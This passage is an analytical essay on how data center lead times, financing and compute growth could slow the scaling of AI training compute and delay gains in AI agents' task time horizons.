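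Choosing a large site therefore does not appear to delay a developer's first gigawatt. But a developer who wants to use 2 GW in one place for a single training run has to wait much longer.

Projections for the newer Stargate sites are weak evidence about whether larger sites take longer to build. In April 2026 Epoch AI projected that a 1.2 GW site in Milam County, Texas, and a 2 GW site in Shackelford County would both take from the third quarter of 2025 to the fourth quarter of 2028, despite the difference in size. But it gave the same finishing quarter for all five of the new gigawatt-scale sites, whatever their size, starting date or power source, which looks more like a common deadline than five separate estimates.

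SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring of construction, makes the strongest claim that larger sites don't take longer to build. Its *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 American projects scheduled to open in 2025. It finds that large campuses were often finished as fast as smaller facilities or faster, and that the median build time had fallen by five months. SynMax credits modular designs, closer control of suppliers and temporary structures such as Meta's tents.

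However, the 138 projects total 9 GW, an average of about 65 MW each, which is less than half of one building at Abilene. The finding may well hold for ordinary data centers, but it is very little evidence of whether 2 GW takes longer to build than 1 GW. SynMax also publishes no build times by size class, so outsiders can't check how large the differences were, and it sells the forecasts it recommends planners switch to.

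### What the build times leave out

All these figures start at groundbreaking, which makes sites with existing buildings or power infrastructure look faster to build. The warehouse at Colossus 2 dates from 2023, and the Southaven plant came with high-voltage lines, so the 16 months exclude the time needed to build the shell and develop a power site. Abilene's first substation was two years old when Crusoe broke ground.

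The data leaves out the time before land is cleared, which could also hide longer lead times at larger sites. A 2 GW campus may need new power plants and years of negotiation with a utility, while a 100 MW project can sometimes use spare capacity on existing lines. If the developer waits for the power agreement before clearing land, the data doesn't include those extra years. It includes them for Hyperion only because Meta started building long before the power was ready.

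Projects that never start are also missing, because Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has begun and completion looks reasonably likely. A project abandoned after five years in a grid queue never enters the database. The number of such projects may be large. According to SynMax, nearly 600 American projects with over 30 GW of capacity were at one point due to open in 2026, but by April only about 200, with around 10 GW, still seemed likely to, though some of the rest will open later. Build times from either source therefore describe projects that had already overcome the problems most likely to stop them.

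Even among the sites that Epoch AI tracks, averaging only the finished ones underestimates build times, because slower sites are still under construction. The three sites that have reached 1 GW took a median of 25 months (New Carlisle), which matches Epoch AI's typical figure of 2.1 years. Fairwater Wisconsin has already passed 40 months without reaching 1 GW, and it will raise the average when it does.

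## Do longer lead times slow the growth of training compute?

A long lead time does not slow growth by itself. If every site takes three years and a developer starts a larger one each year, a larger site still opens each year. Growth slows only if lead times lengthen as clusters get bigger, or if developers wait for one round of building to pay off before starting the next, and Edelman and Ho expect both.

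### Edelman and Ho's argument

Nobody knows how much revenue a much larger cluster would bring in, and overestimating it gets more expensive as clusters grow. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cost nearly $10 billion, and expanding compute a thousandfold would probably cost at least a thousand times more. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to expand compute in steps, perhaps tenfold each, and to check the returns on each step before paying for the next.

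Larger steps also run into slower kinds of projects:

| Main constraint | One lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
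| Building a new cutting-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Upgrading a fab takes about two years because the equipment, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then need time to install it and raise the share of working chips. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about four and a half years, which fits the estimate for a new fab.

Edelman and Ho summarize the table as one extra year of lead time for every tenfold increase in compute. A straight line through the middle of each row has almost exactly that slope. Without the new fab, the slope falls to about 0.8 years, so the estimate depends on a level of spending that no lab has reached. Edelman and Ho use a year everywhere except in their closing caveat, where the estimate becomes 8 months. The caveat allows that lead times may rise by only 4 months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months".

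The new fab doesn't fit well in a table of one lab's spending, because chipmakers plan fabs around demand from all their customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that total AI capital spending will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. Fab capacity may therefore limit every lab well before any single lab has $300 billion of compute.

### Where the five-year delay comes from

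Edelman and Ho use OpenAI's compute stock as an example. They put it at over $15 billion in September 2025, growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion after 5.3 years, or around 2030. With longer lead times, they expect it to reach $1 trillion around 2035.

The paper describes the adjustment in words and gives no formula, so the calculations below are not from the paper. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 1.8 tenfold steps. If each step adds a year and the rounds of building overlap, the total delay is only 1.8 years, and OpenAI reaches its trillion-dollar stock of compute in late 2032. A tenfold increase then takes 3.9 years instead of 2.9, which slows growth from 2.2x to about 1.8x a year.

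The delay reaches five years only if the extra time accumulates from round to round. This would happen if OpenAI expanded 2.2-fold in each round and started a new round only after seeing the results of the last. A 2.2-fold expansion is about a third of a tenfold step on a log scale, so each round takes about 0.34 years longer than the one before. After five rounds, the extra time totals 0.34 + 0.68 + 1.03 + 1.37 + 1.71 = 5.1 years, and the stock is about $770 billion. That brings the date to late 2035, close to Edelman and Ho's result.

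The next table extends both calculations to the full $1 trillion and to the smaller increases in Edelman and Ho's caveat.

| Extra lead time per tenfold step | Delay if rounds overlap | Yearly growth | Delay if each round waits | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.8 years | 1.8× | 5.8 years | 1.5× |
| 8 months | 1.2 years | 1.9× | 3.9 years | 1.6× |
| 4 months | 0.6 years | 2.0× | 1.9 years | 1.8× |

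The total delay also depends on the size of the rounds. With the tenfold steps that Edelman and Ho use to illustrate investors' caution, OpenAI would reach $1.5 trillion in two rounds, delayed by one year and two years respectively, for a total of three years instead of five. The 2035 date therefore requires investors who both wait for results and expand in small steps.

All these growth rates are in dollars. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, computing power grows about 3.3 times a year when dollar growth is 2.2 times, and about 2.7 times when it is 1.8 times.

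### Do investors wait?

When Anthropic announced a $50 billion buildout in November 2025, its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI has identified nearly $50 billion of debt for the project, much of it arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. The money for chips is released in stages as equipment arrives to serve as collateral. This differs from the caution Edelman and Ho describe because the releases don't depend on how well Anthropic's models sell.

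The lenders wanted protection, and Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders demanded 8.5 percent interest on the other $4.5 billion, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt. A supplier with a strong balance sheet is therefore taking on part of the deal's risk. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to repeat the arrangement for more than 20 GW of computing through 2028.

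Other spending also grew quickly. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

Investors can commit early partly because they can learn about demand before a new cluster opens. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. That revenue came from models running on existing clusters, so a lender considering a site for 2029 can already use it as evidence of demand. It doesn't show whether customers will pay for ten times as much computing.

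Waiting can also be expensive. In December 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accused some competitors of "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, a newsletter by taekim, recounts his remark and argues that Anthropic had underestimated demand and would suffer for it. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in 2025. Investors had nonetheless liked Anthropic's restraint. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's heavy spending was reducing demand for its shares.

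The evidence for caution grew stronger in the fall of 2026. Worldwide AI-related debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026). JPMorgan tightened its lending, and yields on the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out chips, rose above 15 percent. The timing was bad for the big technology companies. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* had projected that, starting in the third quarter, five of them would spend more on capital investment than their operations brought in, making them more dependent on outside money.

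In early November, the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and the Nasdaq entered a correction, meaning it had dropped at least 10 percent from its peak. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the fall to midterm voters' support for limits on data centers, so the fall reflected political risk as well as doubts about returns.

Construction budgets had barely changed by then. Between July and October, the four companies' combined spending plans for 2026 went from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion. Only Microsoft cut its plan, by $5 billion, because other companies were late delivering capacity to it, so delays held back a small amount of spending without any loss of confidence. But companies had committed most of their 2026 spending before credit tightened, and a lasting shortage of money would show up first in new projects for 2028 and later.

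### Training runs can outgrow the compute stock

Edelman and Ho project the compute stock, which is also used for experiments and serving users. Training compute can grow faster than the stock for a while if developers train for longer or use more of their chips for the largest run.

Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. If a run would take more than about nine months, the developer would do better to start later with better chips and algorithms. On current trends, runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a plausible range of August 2025 to September 2029.

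In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman, both of Epoch AI, discussed an even earlier limit on the length of training runs. Edelman considers three to six months reasonable, since a developer has to turn the trained model into a product before competitors do. She estimates that if runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow 2.5 to 3 times a year instead of five. Her estimate implies that run length had been growing by more than 1.4 times a year, because without growth of 1.4 times, compute would still grow about 3.6 times a year.

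Using a larger share of the chips could help for longer. xAI trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips when its cluster had between 100,000 and 200,000. At OpenAI, research and training took about half of all compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the same was true in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of the total, and OpenAI could in principle more than quadruple their share. If the total stock of compute triples each year, a fourfold increase in that share would support fivefold annual growth in training compute for about 2.7 years. By then, nothing would be left for experiments or customers, so the practical limit comes much sooner. Edelman and Ho expected reallocation to sustain fivefold annual growth for one or two years from September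 2025.

A single training run also needs enough chips in one place, or a fast network between sites. In November 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest run two years later would need about 2.5 million H100e, 25 times as many as Grok 4 used. It concluded that single sites could support a run of this size, because Microsoft planned about twice that capacity at Fairwater in Wisconsin. Since then, Fairwater's expected completion has slipped to May 2028. In Epoch AI's June 2026 projections, the only site to pass 2.5 million H100e by November 2027 is a campus in Cedar Rapids, built by the data center company QTS.

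### Growth since the forecast

Epoch AI's more recent data shows little sign of a slowdown so far. The rates below are in computing power unless marked as spending.

| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips sold | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| OpenAI's compute stock | About 4× | End of 2023 to end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | Latest estimate, November 2026 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | Latest estimate, November 2026 |
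| Largest single site | 3.3× | August 2024 to mid-2026 |
| Training compute of frontier models | 5× | Since 2020 |

OpenAI had 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so its computing capacity grew faster than its power capacity, rising about 17-fold in H100 equivalents over those two years. The spending estimates come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which puts Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion.

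OpenAI's spending is therefore growing faster than the 2.2 times a year in Edelman and Ho's example. They calculated that rate from just two estimates, $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. If OpenAI's compute stock tripled each year from $15 billion, it would reach $1 trillion in mid-2029. Adding a year for each tenfold increase, with overlapping rounds, would delay that to 2031. Edelman and Ho's trend reaches $1 trillion at about the same time with no delay, so their choice of starting trend affects the date as much as the lead times do.

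The labs can't outgrow the rest of the industry forever. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start at 20 percent and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, which would bring their share to about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the supply of chips, so Edelman and Ho's fab constraint would apply directly. Continuing to quadruple it each year would require the world to more than double its AI investment annually.

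Annual growth in the computing power of newly sold chips has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5 times. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the drop from that pace is weak evidence about the effect of lead times.

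The size of the largest single site is the measure closest to the size of a training cluster. It has been growing by an estimated 3.3 times a year, faster than the 2.5 times a year (a doubling every nine months) that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found for the leading systems. Plausible errors in the site data could put the current rate anywhere from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year.

Epoch AI expects that growth to pause, with no site having meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Between August 2024 and June 2026, no record in its data lasted as long as six months. It expects the trend to resume in late 2027 or early 2028, when Cedar Rapids should reach 3.5 million H100e and Meta's Hyperion 3.7 million. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's trends dashboard still listed January 2028 for Hyperion, but its Hyperion page, updated later that month, puts the start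 of operations at the end of 2028. If the later date is right, the recovery depends mostly on Cedar Rapids. Even if that site opens on time, the record capacity will have grown only about 2.4 times in the year to November 2027. Longer lead times would produce a pause like this, but with only a handful of giant sites, a single pause could also be chance.

The evidence on training compute itself is the weakest. Epoch AI had little data on closed frontier models after early 2025, and an average since 2020 could hide a recent slowdown. Edelman thought in 2025 that growth had probably fallen below fivefold a year.

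### What a slowdown would do to AI capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. It measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that AI agents can complete with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled every seven months.

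In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A, so Y = F(AC). Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas may get harder to find over time. Compute therefore matters twice, once for training and once for research. Because both compute and the time horizon grew at steady exponential rates, Whitfill and colleagues derive a simple rule:

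growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research and training compute

These growth rates are logarithmic, so if compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year, its growth rate halves, and the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of the language models Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in time horizon within each model family and benchmark, and 95 percent after they corrected for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. The gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and they do not consider the test decisive.

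They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI agents would complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80 percent reliability seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

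The same rule gives a rough estimate of how Edelman and Ho's slowdown would affect the time horizon, though neither group makes this calculation. If growth in compute spending falls from 2.2 to 1.8 times a year, the time horizon doubles every eight months or slightly more, instead of every seven. If spending growth falls to 1.5 times a year, it doubles about every ten months. Both figures assume that chips keep improving at the current rate.

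The model also assumes that compute, not labor, limits research on algorithms. It therefore rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. If AI researchers can make much better use of the compute that labs already have, a slower buildout would delay capabilities less than the model predicts.
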